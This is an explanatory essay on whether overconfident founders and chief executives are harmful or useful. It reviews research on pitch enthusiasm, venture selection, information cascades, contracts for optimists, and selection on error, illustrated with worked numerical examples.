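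A Pitch Factor one standard deviation higher made the students 12.5 points more likely to invest and raised their estimate of the startup's chance of survival by 2 points. But among the startups in the set that had received funding, survival was 11.7 points lower for each standard deviation increase in Pitch Factor. The students' beliefs about how survival varied with Pitch Factor were therefore off by 13.7 points.

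Hu and Ma use this gap to separate the effect of mistaken beliefs from that of taste, since people may simply like backing cheerful founders. In their data, each extra point of expected survival made a student about 2.2 points more likely to invest, so the 13.7-point gap accounts for about 30 points of extra investment. A further 6.7 points remained when they compared decisions made with the same beliefs, and they attribute this to taste. Inaccurate beliefs thus account for 82% of the total and taste for 18%.

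The 82% figure compares the students with hypothetical students who had accurate beliefs and would have marked lively pitches down. The real students were 12.5 points more likely to invest after a lively pitch, and 6.7 of those points remained after accounting for their beliefs. Changes in belief therefore explain a little under half of the real students' response, rather than 82%.

The figure also relies heavily on the 11.7-point difference in survival, which was estimated from only the funded startups in a sample of 62. Given that estimate's usual margin of error, the share due to beliefs could be from about half to nearly nine tenths. But the direction of the students' mistake matters more here than the exact share. They expected the startups with lively pitches to survive more often, but those startups survived less often.

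### Enthusiasm and overconfidence

A founder may sound excited because she is overconfident, naturally cheerful or well rehearsed. Hu and Ma measured positive delivery but had no record of what the founders believed about their chances. Their results could mean that investors favour overconfident people, or that they favour extroverts who judge their prospects accurately.

One result even seems to count against the view. Founders who used more words about ability and competitiveness were *less* likely to get funding, by 4.9 points for each standard deviation, the largest effect of any single feature in the study. One might expect founders who overestimate themselves to use more of these words.

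Investors may dislike boasting but respond to excitement about a product. In that case, optimism about a market would attract money more easily than an openly inflated view of oneself. It's also possible that founders talk about their ability when they have little else to show, and that investors notice. The word counts fit both explanations.

The sums were also small, with each accelerator paying a fixed amount between $20,000 and $150,000 on a standard contract. An investor putting in tens of millions has more reason and more time to check a founder's claims. The founder's delivery might then matter less, although knowing a persuasive founder for longer could also make it matter more.

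### How much weight investors and boards put on people

Venture investors often describe their choice as one between the jockey (the founders) and the horse (the product and its market). For *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) obtained the records of a Chicago venture firm that considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021. The firm specialises in very young companies. Its typical first investment was $35,000 from its first fund and $375,000 from its third.

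The firm examined 366 companies closely and invested in 114. It scored all 366 on their team, market, product and prospects for later funding or a sale. The team score covered the founders' experience and skills, their passion for the business, and the company's advisers.

The firm chose fairly well. Of the companies it invested in, 32% later raised at least $10 million in venture capital, compared with 15% of those it scored and turned down. Companies with higher team scores were more likely to raise at least $1 million, but no more likely to raise $10 million or to survive. The product score did predict which companies would raise $10 million or $25 million.

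Raising $1 million mostly shows that other investors also liked a company, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. The team score thus predicted investors' near-term decisions better than it predicted how a company would turn out. This is roughly what we would expect if investors in general were too impressed by founders.

Jang and Kaplan conclude that the firm gave the team too much weight, but their results are mixed. When they compare companies in the same industry and the same quarter, the team score no longer has a statistically clear effect on the firm's decision to invest, while the product score still does. The firm also rejected about 7,200 companies without scoring them and recorded its main reason for each rejection. The team was that reason in less than 1% of cases. An investor strongly swayed by founders would presumably reject more companies because of their founders.

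The team may also matter early and not later for a good reason. Jang and Kaplan cite an argument by the economist Raghuram Rajan that a new company depends on its founder until it has found a product that customers want. After that, the company has to standardise to raise large sums, and its key people become easier to replace. If he is right, investors may be correct to care about the founder at the start, even though how large the company becomes depends on the product.

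Boards may overrate personal qualities as well. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) used 2,603 assessments to compare candidates for chief executive with candidates for other top posts. Among candidates for a post, those with greater general ability and better interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired. The claim that boards overweight interpersonal skill also relies on earlier work on how chief executives performed in the job. Hu and Ma summarise the combined evidence as showing that interpersonal skill helps candidates get hired but is associated with worse performance afterwards in venture-funded firms.

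Being good with people is different from being overconfident, and the two may not go together. Charisma is probably closer to the conviction that early investors are said to reward, but boards seem to have moved away from it. In *Have CEOs Changed?*, Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024) extended the data to more than 4,900 assessments and found that chief executives hired after the global financial crisis were less charismatic than those hired before it. The candidates were also less charismatic, so the change may have begun with who applied.

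### Why one optimistic investor can be enough

A founder can raise money from optimistic investors without convincing the average one. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that when investors disagree about a share and the pessimists can't easily bet against it, its price will reflect the views of the optimists, because they buy it while the pessimists stay away. His argument was about the stock market, but it applies even more strongly to a new private company, because there is almost no way to bet against one.

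Suppose a project is weak and each investor who hears about it has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is good. Suppose also that a founder who is convinced the project is good raises this chance to 6.75%. This is a 35% relative increase, the effect Hu and Ma found for one standard deviation of the Pitch Factor. If investors decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is as follows.

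| Investors approached | Ordinary founder | Convinced founder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 75% |
| 50 | 92% | 97% |

A convinced founder does better in every row, but the number of investors she approaches matters much more than her manner. Overconfidence may therefore help founders more by making them persistent than by making them persuasive. A realistic founder with a weak project has a 23% chance of getting money from the first five investors. If all five reject her, she might conclude that the project is weak and give up. A founder who is sure that those five were wrong has a reason to approach 15 more, and her chance of getting money from at least one of the 20 is 75%.

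Investors talk to one another and read the same material, so their mistakes are not independent and the true chances rise more slowly than in the table. But they still disagree a great deal. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make decisions?*, analysed more than 18,500 scores that one accelerator's staff gave to over 7,000 applicants. People who had read the same application often scored it very differently. If the accelerator had relied only on each startup's lowest pre-interview score, almost half of the startups it eventually funded might not have reached a first interview.

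Some of this disagreement had little to do with the business. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or school gave scores 8–11% higher at the first stage than judges who didn't. Fitzgerald and Ray found this favouritism when judges scored alone, but not when they discussed the startup as a group. A founder who meets many investors one at a time therefore has a fair chance of finding somebody who likes her for reasons unrelated to her project.

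The Chicago firm's records also show that a single rejection can mean little. Jang and Kaplan found that 24% of the companies it rejected without scoring, excluding those turned down for being in the wrong part of the country, raised at least $1 million in venture capital. Some of these were surely good companies that the firm had misjudged. Others will have been bad investments, because the investor keenest on a company is likely to have overestimated it, even if nobody is biased.

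How strongly Miller's argument applies depends on how much money the founder needs. Suppose 20 investors hold different opinions of a project. If the most optimistic investor can pay for all of it, only her opinion matters. If the founder needs money from ten investors, he has to satisfy the tenth most optimistic, whose opinion is close to the average. Unusual optimists can therefore easily supply a small first investment, but a very large one should require broader agreement. The exceptions are when the optimists are very rich, or when they care little how much damage a failure would do because they can lose only their stake.

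### Contracts written for optimists

Financiers may be harder to fool than this suggests. About half of new companies close within four years, according to Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*, and people who lend to them regularly will have noticed that confident founders often fail. Landier and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, argue that lenders can separate optimists from realists by offering a choice of loans. The two groups choose differently, so lenders don't have to judge founders by their manner.

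In an example with invented numbers, a founder chooses between a long-term and a short-term loan for a business with a 50% chance of a good first year. With the long-term loan, she keeps $40,000 after a good year and $20,000 after a bad one. The short-term loan falls due at the end of the year. With it, she keeps $60,000 after a good year, but after a bad one she can't repay, so the lender takes control and she keeps nothing.

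Both loans leave her with $30,000 on average. A realist who dislikes risk takes the long-term loan because it protects her in a bad year. An optimist who puts the chance of a good year at 80% expects to keep $36,000 with the long-term loan and $48,000 with the short-term one, so she takes the short-term loan. She is in effect betting on her own success, and the lender accepts the bet because he thinks a bad year is more likely than she does.

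The short-term loan also lets the lender intervene. In an earlier version of the paper, Thesmar and Landier argue that optimism may make founders work harder but makes them worse at changing course, because they give too little weight to bad news. A lender whose loan falls due after a bad year can insist on a change that the founder would have put off.

Landier and Thesmar tested the model on a large set of French entrepreneurs, comparing what they had expected with what happened. The entrepreneurs' errors tended to persist, and individual characteristics partly explained them. Those who were too optimistic used more short-term debt, even after controlling for their firms' risk.

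The persistence of the errors suggests that they were more than bad luck. But an entrepreneur who expected growth and then had an unlucky year also looks like an optimist in such data, and a struggling firm may have to rely on short-term credit because nobody will offer it anything else. The correlation fits the model but does not prove that lenders recognised the optimists or that the optimists chose their loans for the reason the model gives.

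Even if the model is right, it only partly rebuts this view, because the optimists in the model still get funded. A lender who has protected himself has no reason to stop an optimist from running a company, so well-informed lenders could leave just as many overconfident founders in charge as naive ones would. The difference is in who bears the losses from a founder's mistakes and how soon somebody can correct them.

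The remedy also needs contracts that differ between founders. The accelerators that Hu and Ma studied offered all their startups in a given year the same sum on standard terms, so an optimistic founder could not reveal her optimism through her choice of contract. Fitzgerald and Ray report that simple agreements, under which an investor pays now and receives shares in a later funding round, seem to have replaced convertible debt as the usual contract for first investments. Many of these agreements have no repayment date, so the investor cannot demand his money back after a bad year.

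Fitzgerald and Ray estimate that when a startup has one year less of cash left, the cap on the price at which an investor's money converts into shares is 24% lower. An overconfident founder who spends too quickly will therefore have to give up more of her company to raise money, although by then she may have found another optimistic investor to fund her.

Larger companies can agree to covenants, which are conditions that let a lender step in if the company breaches them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (2020) describes a model in which firms agree to tighter covenants when more information is likely to arrive before the decision to continue or close a project. The effect is stronger when the manager is more optimistic, and it vanishes when the manager and lender start with the same beliefs. If little is likely to emerge about a risk before that decision, firms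 in the model have less reason to accept tight covenants, even when the lender knows the manager is an optimist.

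## The view that overconfident leaders are worth having

Boards and investors may benefit from ending up with overconfident leaders. When such leaders act on their own information instead of copying, others can learn from what they do. Inside a company, they can also offset too much caution.

### How copying leads a group astray

Suppose 21 farmers decide in turn whether to plant a new variety of seed. It is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and nobody will find out which until the harvest, after everyone has chosen. Each farmer has tested the seed on a small plot, and each test has a 70% chance of being right. The farmers can see what their neighbours plant but not each other's test results.

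Ann chooses first and knows only her own test result, so she plants the new seed if the test went well. Ben can work out Ann's result from her choice. If she planted and his test also went well, he plants too. If his test went badly, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carla chooses next. If Ann and Ben both planted the new seed, she knows that Ann's test went well and that Ben's probably did. Together these outweigh a single bad result, so she plants it too, even if her own test went badly. Her choice therefore gives the next farmer no new information, so he is in the same position and also plants it, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each person copies earlier choices and ignores private information. If Ann and Ben choose differently, their results cancel out and Carla has to rely on her own test.

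When the new seed is better, Ann and Ben both plant it 59.5% of the time, both refuse it 19.5% of the time, and split 21% of the time. A split only delays the outcome, so the chance of a cascade on the wrong choice is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%, even though every farmer reasons correctly. The chance is the same when the new seed is worse.

If the farmers had shared all 21 test results and followed the majority, they would have been right 97.4% of the time instead of 75.3%. Even sharing only three results would have made them right 78.4% of the time, which is better than the cascade.

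The farmers' problem is a version of the basic model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Welch and colleagues. They show that when people see only each other's choices, their accuracy always improves by less than half as much as it would if they saw each other's information. For the farmers, the figure is about 18%. As a real example of such copying, the survey cites research on patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

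### What an overconfident person adds

In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, Bernardo and Welch (2001) argue that a group does better if some of its members are overconfident enough to ignore the herd. They call these members entrepreneurs. An entrepreneur acts on her private information, so other people can infer it from what she does. But she makes more mistakes than those who follow the herd, and in the model she dies more often.

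Their entrepreneurs overestimate the accuracy of their own information, which is a form of overprecision. Even a tiny amount can help. Suppose Ben thinks his test is slightly more accurate than it is. When his result conflicts with Ann's choice, he now follows his own test instead of tossing a coin, so Carla can infer both results. Bikhchandani and colleagues work through this case. By their formula, if tests are right 70% of the time, Ben's overconfidence raises the chance of ending in the right cascade from 75.3% to 80.6%. Ben is no worse off, because he is right 70% of the time either way.

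Ignoring a cascade that has already started makes a person more likely to be wrong. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have planted the new seed and Dora goes by her test alone. She will be right 70% of the time, compared with 75.3% if she copied them. If she refuses the seed, and the others know how she decides, the chance that planting is right falls to 57%. The next farmer's choice can then depend on their own test, so the cascade stops and the group starts learning again.

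Dora helps only because the others know that her test is no better than theirs. Suppose instead that Ann is overconfident, and the others take her confidence as a sign that her test was slightly more accurate. Ben will copy her even if his test disagrees, and so will everyone else. The group then relies on one test and is right only 70% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe this effect for people who really are slightly better informed, but the same thing happens if others only believe they are. Investors who mistake a founder's confidence for quality would lose much of the benefit that Bernardo and Welch describe.

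A group can also learn its members' private information without relying on overconfident people. It can publish the test results, or ask some people to choose before they see what others have done. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in order from most junior to most senior, and that some courts still do something similar, which stops junior judges from copying senior ones. Overconfidence is most useful where people can't or won't share what they know.

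### How many entrepreneurs a group needs

According to Bernardo and Welch, the best share of entrepreneurs in a group balances the information they provide against their higher death rate. That share depends on the group's size, the degree of overconfidence and the accuracy of people's private information.

A simplified version of the farmers' problem shows why group size matters so much. Suppose the entrepreneurs choose first, each by her own test, and everyone else copies the majority of them. Adding two entrepreneurs makes the followers more accurate, but those two would have done better as followers. The table gives the number of entrepreneurs that leads to the most right choices across the whole group.

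| Size of group | Best number of entrepreneurs | Share of the group | How often followers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 84% |
| 100 | 19 | 19% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 43 | 4.3% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 67 | 0.7% | 99.97% |

The entrepreneurs themselves are right only 70% of the time in every row. It is worth having more entrepreneurs in a larger group because more people benefit from what they reveal, but the best number of entrepreneurs grows far more slowly than the group. In a group of 100, that number falls from 19 to 7 if the tests are right 90% of the time, and rises to 31 if they are right 60% of the time.

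Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, study a harder case, in which the people who ignore the crowd are scattered through the queue and nobody knows who they are. The best policy is for the person in position t to ignore the crowd with probability c/t, where c is a constant. With 70% accuracy, c is about 24 by their formula, so the 1,000th person should ignore the crowd about 2.4% of the time, which leaves roughly a 0.7% chance of error at that position. They conclude that the ideal number of entrepreneurs grows with the logarithm of the group's size, as in the table. Bernardo and Welch's simulations also suggested that the best share of entrepreneurs shrinks towards zero when they ignore the crowd completely.

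This view therefore supports having a few overconfident people in a large group, which is a much weaker claim than that leaders in general should be overconfident. Malmendier and Tate's estimate that about 40% of chief executives are overconfident would be far more than several hundred companies need if they were all watching one another. The comparison is loose, since Malmendier and Tate measure a different error and companies don't make the same decision one after another.

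### How overconfident they should be

Peres and colleagues distinguish two kinds of entrepreneur in Bernardo and Welch's model. Modestly overconfident entrepreneurs give some weight to what others have done, while extremely overconfident ones give it none. If entrepreneurs are only modestly overconfident, they too will be persuaded once enough people make the same choice, and the group can stay wrong forever. With extremely overconfident entrepreneurs, the group can eventually learn the truth. A large group therefore benefits most from a very small number of extremely overconfident entrepreneurs.

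In a different model, it helps if everyone makes the same small error. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, assume that people read their own information correctly but underrate everyone else's. This is closer to what Moore and Healy call overplacement. Signals vary in strength, and very occasionally someone receives one strong enough to overturn any consensus.

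Arieli and colleagues use an exponent, α, to describe how rare these strong signals are. The chance that a signal leads someone to give one of the two answers a probability below q shrinks in proportion to q^α as q approaches zero. If α is 2, signals ten times as extreme are a hundred times as rare.

In this model, people who judge each other correctly all settle on the right choice, but if α is above 1, the expected number of wrong choices along the way is infinite. That number becomes finite if people overestimate others' α by less than 1. If the true α is 2, for example, believing it is 2.5 makes the number finite. If people believe it is 3 or more, they pay so little attention to others that the group never settles. If they believe it is 1.5, they defer too much and can stay wrong permanently. When the overestimate is less than 1, each person still does worse than she would by judging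 others correctly, but later people gain from what her choice reveals.

Experiments suggest that many people already rely too heavily on their own information. Arieli and colleagues cite Georg Weizsäcker's review of 13 experiments, which found that participants would have done better to give other people's choices more weight. If that holds outside the laboratory, wrong cascades should be rarer than the farmers' example implies, and adding overconfident leaders should help less. But the evidence is mixed. Another experiment that Arieli and colleagues cite found many people who did this and many who did not, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' wrong choices over their own information.

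### Why the trait might survive

Bernardo and Welch use group selection to explain why entrepreneurs persist even if they die more often than other people. In group selection, a trait can spread because groups that have it do better, even though it harms the individuals who carry it.

Suppose two villages have 100 people each. The first has 20 entrepreneurs, and the second has none. The first village learns more, so in each generation its entrepreneurs multiply by 1.3 and its other residents by 1.5. The second village keeps making poor choices, and its population shrinks by a tenth per generation. After one generation, entrepreneurs have fallen from 20% to 17.8% of the first village. But they have risen from 10% to 11.0% of the two villages combined, because the first village has grown so much.

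The rise doesn't last. At those rates, the entrepreneurs' share of the combined population peaks at 11.5% after two generations, returns to 10.0% after five, and falls to 5.6% after ten. By then almost everybody lives in the first village, where the entrepreneurs' share has been falling from the start. This is the usual objection to group selection in biology. People who enjoy the group's benefits without making the sacrifice do better inside every group, so the trait declines unless new groups keep forming with different mixes and poorly informed groups keep dying out.

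Bernardo and Welch describe the long-run mix as a trade-off between the fitness of the group and that of its overconfident members. This mix need not be best for the group. Since entrepreneurs do worse than their neighbours, one would expect fewer of them to survive than would be best for the group.

Their model explains why overconfidence persists, but it includes neither investors nor promotions, so it is not evidence that boards or funds select overconfident people because they are useful. In the model, a high death rate limits the number of entrepreneurs. Adding promotions or investors could weaken that limit, because promotion contests may reward overconfident people, as Goel and Thakor argue, and an investor may fund a founder whose last company failed. The number of overconfident leaders could then rise above the best level for the group, and nothing in the original model would bring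 it back down.

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, offer an explanation that doesn't need group selection. In their model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each misjudges his rival's strength by a random amount and claims the resource if he thinks he is stronger.

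An individual who overestimates his own strength claims resources more often. He loses some fights he should have avoided, but he also gets resources that a stronger, more cautious rival leaves unclaimed. When errors about rivals follow a bell curve, overconfidence wins out if the value of the resource (r) is more than about 0.7 times the loss from a fight (c), and underconfidence wins out below that. The more uncertain individuals are about their rivals, the larger the best bias.

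The advantage of overconfidence depends on the rule that individuals claim only when they think they are stronger. Suppose the resource is worth 3 and fighting reduces an individual's payoff by 1. He has a 30% chance that his rival will back off, and a 40% chance of winning if they fight. Claiming is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (0.4 × 3 − 1), or 1.04 on average, so it is better than walking away even though he is probably the weaker one. Under the rule, an unbiased individual would walk away. Someone who calculated the average payoff correctly would claim without being overconfident. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that this calculation is possible but think it demands much more of the mind, and they see overconfidence as a shortcut to the same behaviour. This is more plausible for animals than for a company whose finance department can do the calculation.

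### A cure for caution

Shareholders with money in many companies want each one to accept any project with a positive expected profit, but a risk-averse chief executive will turn some down. In Goel and Thakor's model, moderate overconfidence corrects this underinvestment and raises the company's value, but strong overconfidence leads the chief executive to invest too much.

In a hypothetical example, a chief executive considers many projects, which would lose $10 million each on average. She gets a forecast of each project's profit. The true profits and the forecast errors both have a variance of 200, so she should give equal weight to a project's forecast and to the average profit across all projects. A forecast of $20 million therefore means an expected profit of (20 − 10) ÷ 2, or $5 million.

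Shareholders want her to accept every project with a forecast above $10 million. But after she has seen the forecast, the profit still has a variance of 100. If she subtracts 0.05 times the variance, the penalty is 5, so she accepts only projects with forecasts above $20 million.

An overconfident chief executive thinks forecasts are more accurate than they are. She therefore expects too much profit after a good forecast and underestimates the remaining risk. Both errors make her more willing to invest.

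| Error variance she believes in | Lowest forecast she accepts | Projects accepted | Average gain per project considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (correct) | $20 million | 6.7% | $0.63 million |
| 100 | $10 million | 15.9% | $0.83 million |
| 50 | $5 million | 22.7% | $0.75 million |
| 0 | $0 | 30.9% | $0.44 million |

A chief executive who believes the error variance is half its true size makes exactly the choices shareholders want, because her overconfidence cancels out her caution. If she believes it is a quarter of its true size, she accepts some projects that lose money on average, but in this example shareholders still do better than with a cautious chief executive who judges the forecasts correctly. If she trusts the forecasts completely, shareholders do worse than with the cautious one.

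Lower risk aversion never causes this second problem. If the chief executive judges the forecasts correctly but her penalty for variance is halved, she accepts forecasts above $15 million. With no penalty, she accepts those above $10 million, which is what shareholders want, and she has no reason to go lower. Shareholders therefore gain as she becomes less risk-averse, until she is indifferent to risk, whereas overconfidence hurts them past a certain point. A board that can reduce her personal losses from a failed project may not need an overconfident chief executive.

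### Gathering too little information

Goel and Thakor also find that overconfident chief executives invest too little in information. Suppose a project will either earn or lose $20 million and, on the evidence so far, has a 70% chance of success. A $2 million study would show for certain whether it will succeed. Going ahead without the study is worth $8 million on average. With the study, the company goes ahead only if the project will succeed, which is worth $14 million on average, or $12 million after paying for the study.

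A chief executive who thinks the evidence makes success 95% likely sees only a 5% chance that the study will save the company $20 million. She therefore values the study at $1 million and doesn't commission it, which leaves the company $4 million worse off on average. A bold leader, who minds risk less but isn't overconfident, still sees a 30% chance of failure and pays for the study. A company can therefore tell an overconfident leader from a bold one by how much she tries to find out before committing its money.

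This finding weakens the argument from cascades, which assumes that entrepreneurs' private information is as good as everyone else's. Suppose a group of 100 includes 19 entrepreneurs who are so sure of themselves that they test carelessly and are right only 60% of the time. The majority among them is then right 81% of the time, down from 97%.

Overconfidence may also produce more information than copying does, though less than an independent person with accurate beliefs would gather. An overconfident farmer who expects to rely on her own result has a reason to run a test, which she would not have if she intended to copy her neighbours.

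### When failures spread

Both arguments assume that the damage from a failure doesn't spread. In Bernardo and Welch's model, an entrepreneur who fails may die, but the group survives and has learned from her choice. In Goel and Thakor's model, the company's value already includes the losses from a bad project.

*Overconfidence and Diversification* relies on a similar assumption. It argues that a principal (someone who depends on what others do on her behalf) may prefer overconfident agents if she is risk-averse, because they help spread the overall risk. If 100 farmers copy one another, nearly all will be right or nearly all will be wrong. If each goes by her own test, about 70 will be right, and rarely fewer than 60. A landowner who collects rent from all of them might well accept a slightly lower average to avoid a total loss.

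But if one farmer's failure could ruin all the others, making failures independent would be dangerous. Suppose each wrong choice has some chance of releasing a crop disease that destroys every farm. The table compares two groups of 100. In one, everybody makes the same choice, which is right 75.3% of the time. In the other, 19 entrepreneurs choose first and the rest copy what most of them chose.

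| Chance that one wrong choice ruins everyone | Group survives if everyone copies | Group survives with 19 entrepreneurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | 84% | 93% |
| 5% | 75% | 73% |
| 10% | 75% | 55% |
| 100% | 75% | 0.1% |

When failures seldom spread, entrepreneurs still protect the group by making it less likely that everyone will be wrong at once. In this example, their advantage disappears when the chance that a failure spreads reaches just under 5%. Above that, the group would be safer if everyone copied, even though the copiers would be wrong far more often. These figures cover a single decision, and a group that faces the same danger repeatedly has less and less chance of surviving.

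Goel and Thakor's result is just as sensitive to losses outside the company. Suppose every project in the investment example also does an average of $5 million of damage to people who own no shares in the company. When that damage is counted, only projects with forecasts above $20 million are worthwhile, so the chief executive who seemed too cautious now makes the right choices. She adds $0.29 million per project considered. The moderately overconfident one, who was ideal for shareholders, adds only $0.04 million, and the one who believes the error variance is 50 loses $0.39 million. Shareholders would still prefer either of the two overconfident executives to the cautious one.

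The objection to group selection is also stronger when failures spread. Even on Bernardo and Welch's account, a useful level of overconfidence survives only because there are many groups, and the badly run ones decline while others replace them. If a village had too many entrepreneurs, its neighbours would eventually outgrow it. That correction doesn't work if the village's mistakes also destroy its neighbours, or if there is only one group.

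A trait's survival so far also does not show that it is safe now. Johnson and Fowler suggest that overconfidence may have been useful in our evolutionary past and become harmful in many modern settings, where conflict now does more damage relative to its rewards. In their model, the bias also grows with uncertainty, and they expect it to be particularly common where people deal with new or complex technologies. They warn that people are likely to become overconfident "in precisely the most dangerous of scenarios".

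## The view that honest errors are enough

Founders can look overconfident as a group even if nobody is biased, because the people who start companies will mostly be those whose estimates came out too high. Given this effect, called selection on error, the earlier assumption that some candidates are overconfident before anyone selects them may be unnecessary.

### An example with a 20% chance of success

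Suppose 1,000 people each consider starting a venture that has a 20% chance of success. None of them knows this figure, so each person studies her plan and makes an estimate. The estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so the group is right on average. Anyone whose estimate is 30% or more goes ahead.

The threshold is 10 points above the average, or 1.25 standard deviations. On a bell curve 10.6% of values lie above that point, so 106 people start a venture. The average of all the values above a threshold is

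average + standard deviation × (height of the standard curve at the threshold ÷ share above it)

The height of the standard normal curve at 1.25 is 0.183, so the entrants' average estimate is 20 + 8 × (0.183 ÷ 0.106), or about 34%. Together they expect 36 successes but get about 21.

The 894 people who stay out put their chances at 18% on average, which is slightly too low. Nobody notices their mistakes, because they never start a venture. In a survey, founders would be almost twice as hopeful as people who considered a venture and dropped it, even though all of them came from the same unbiased group.

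The effect persists even if the candidates are too pessimistic on average. If every estimate were 5 points lower, only 3% of people would enter, but their average estimate of their chances would still be 33%. The effect also grows with the size of the errors. If the errors had a standard deviation of 12 points, perhaps because the technology is new and there is little evidence about it, 20% of people would enter and their average estimate would be 37%.

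According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Entrepreneurs Fail*, J. Richard Harrison and James March described a more general version in 1984, in which a person who picks the best-looking of several alternatives is usually disappointed by it. Many founders probably consider more than one idea. Someone who looks at ten ideas, each with a true 20% chance of success, has a 67% chance of finding at least one that seems to have a chance of 30% or more.

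If 20 investors independently assess one of these ventures with the same accuracy, the highest of their estimates will be about 35% on average. The founder and her keenest investor may therefore agree closely, and each may take the other's view as confirmation. (Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the one who acts is likely to have overrated the benefits, a worry that some extend to the founders of AI companies.)

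### Failure without overconfidence

Hogarth and Karelaia use this reasoning in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* to question the claim that high failure rates show entrepreneurs to be overconfident. In their model, each candidate has an imperfect estimate of her own skill and enters the market if her expected profit is positive. She succeeds if her skill is above a threshold, which is higher in a market with less room. If she fails, she loses her investment, and if she succeeds, she earns more the further her skill exceeds the threshold.

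Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 groups of 100 candidates for each combination of assumptions. The results below are for a correlation of 0.5 between estimated and true skill and a low cost of entry. Overestimates are in standard deviations of skill.

| | Large market | Medium market | Small market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates skilled enough to succeed | 69% | 31% | 16% |
| Candidates who enter | 79% | 11% | 1.4% |
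| Entrants who fail | 24% | 35% | 38% |
| Entrants who fail if candidates underrate themselves by 0.9 | 15% | 20% | 22% |
| Average overestimate among successful entrants | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average overestimate among failures | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Some entrants fail in every simulated market, even when the candidates seriously underrate themselves. Hogarth and Karelaia call this excess entry, a phrase that usually means too many people start businesses. But they count every failure as excess, so some is bound to occur unless people judge their skill perfectly. In the small market, about 140 out of 10,000 unbiased candidates enter and 53 of them fail, while about 1,500 people who would have succeeded stay out. The simulations show that failures are poor evidence of overconfidence, but not that honest errors lead too many people to try.

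The abstract of the 2012 version of *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* states that entrants are more confident than people who stay out and that successful entrants are less confident than failures. In the simulations, failures overestimate their skill by more, mainly because they have less of it. Successful entrants' initial estimates are, if anything, slightly higher, because a higher estimate is a sign of higher skill in this model. An investor who took the second finding as a reason to turn away the most confident founders would be making a mistake.

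### How most people can be above average

*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) argues that when most people rate themselves above average, this does not by itself prove overconfidence, because people who reason correctly from limited information can produce the same pattern. Psychologists have often treated the pattern as proof.

*Overconfidence?* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, explains this with an example about drivers. A third of drivers are highly skilled and never cause accidents, a third have medium skill and a 40% chance of causing one in a given period, and a third have low skill and an 80% chance. No driver knows her own type at first. After one period, 60% of drivers have caused no accident. Each of them should now think she has a 5/9 chance of being highly skilled, a 1/3 chance of having medium skill and a 1/9 chance of having low skill. Her expected chance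 of causing an accident is 22%, compared with 40% for the average driver. So 60% of drivers correctly conclude that the evidence puts them above average.

Nobody in this example has made an error. The beliefs of all the drivers, including those who had accidents, add up to exactly a third of drivers in each type. Benoît and Dubra prove that any share of a population below 100% can rationally rate itself above the median in this way.

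There are limits to what honest reasoning can explain. Suppose 50 people out of 100 each think they are more likely than not to be in the top 20. If their beliefs were accurate on average, at least 25 of them would be in the top 20, which is impossible. At most 40 can rationally hold this belief. Benoît and Dubra apply the limit to a well-known survey by Ola Svenson, in which 46% of American students placed themselves in the top fifth for driving skill. That is 6 points too many, rather than the 26 points that a simple comparison with 20% would suggest. (If people rank themselves by their average expected skill instead, the limit disappears.)

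Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, ran two experiments designed around such limits and found that rational people could have produced the results. But *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2015) reports experiments in which participants rated themselves more highly than a rational population interested only in money would have. So the objection holds against much of the older evidence, but researchers still find some overconfidence when they test for it properly.

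The same reasoning applies to rival companies. Suppose one of two firms is better than the other, and both run a pilot project that the better firm always completes and the worse one completes half the time. Half the time, both pilots succeed. Each firm can then reasonably believe it has a two-thirds chance of being the better one, and an outsider who heard both claims might wrongly conclude that at least one firm was deluded.

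### The correction a rational entrant would make

One objection to the example with 1,000 candidates is that a rational entrant would know about selection on error and correct for it. If she knew that ventures like hers succeed 20% of the time and that her own estimate added no information, she would ignore the estimate and stay out.

Her estimate would be useful if ventures' true chances differed. Suppose those chances average 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and her error also has a standard deviation of 8 points. She should then give equal weight to her estimate and the average, as Moore and Healy's quiz taker did. If she estimates 30%, she should believe the chance is 25%, and she needs an estimate of 40% to conclude that it is 30%.

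| | Entrants who take their estimates at face value | Entrants who correct for error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate needed to enter | 30% | 40% |
| Candidates who enter | 19% | 4% |
| Chance of success they believe they have | 36% | 32% |
| Share who succeed | 28% | 32% |

Entrants who make the correction get what they expect on average. The others are disappointed because they are overprecise, like the forecaster who overreacts to her tips. Honest errors are therefore enough to explain why some ventures fail, but they explain overconfident founders only if those founders also fail to make the correction.

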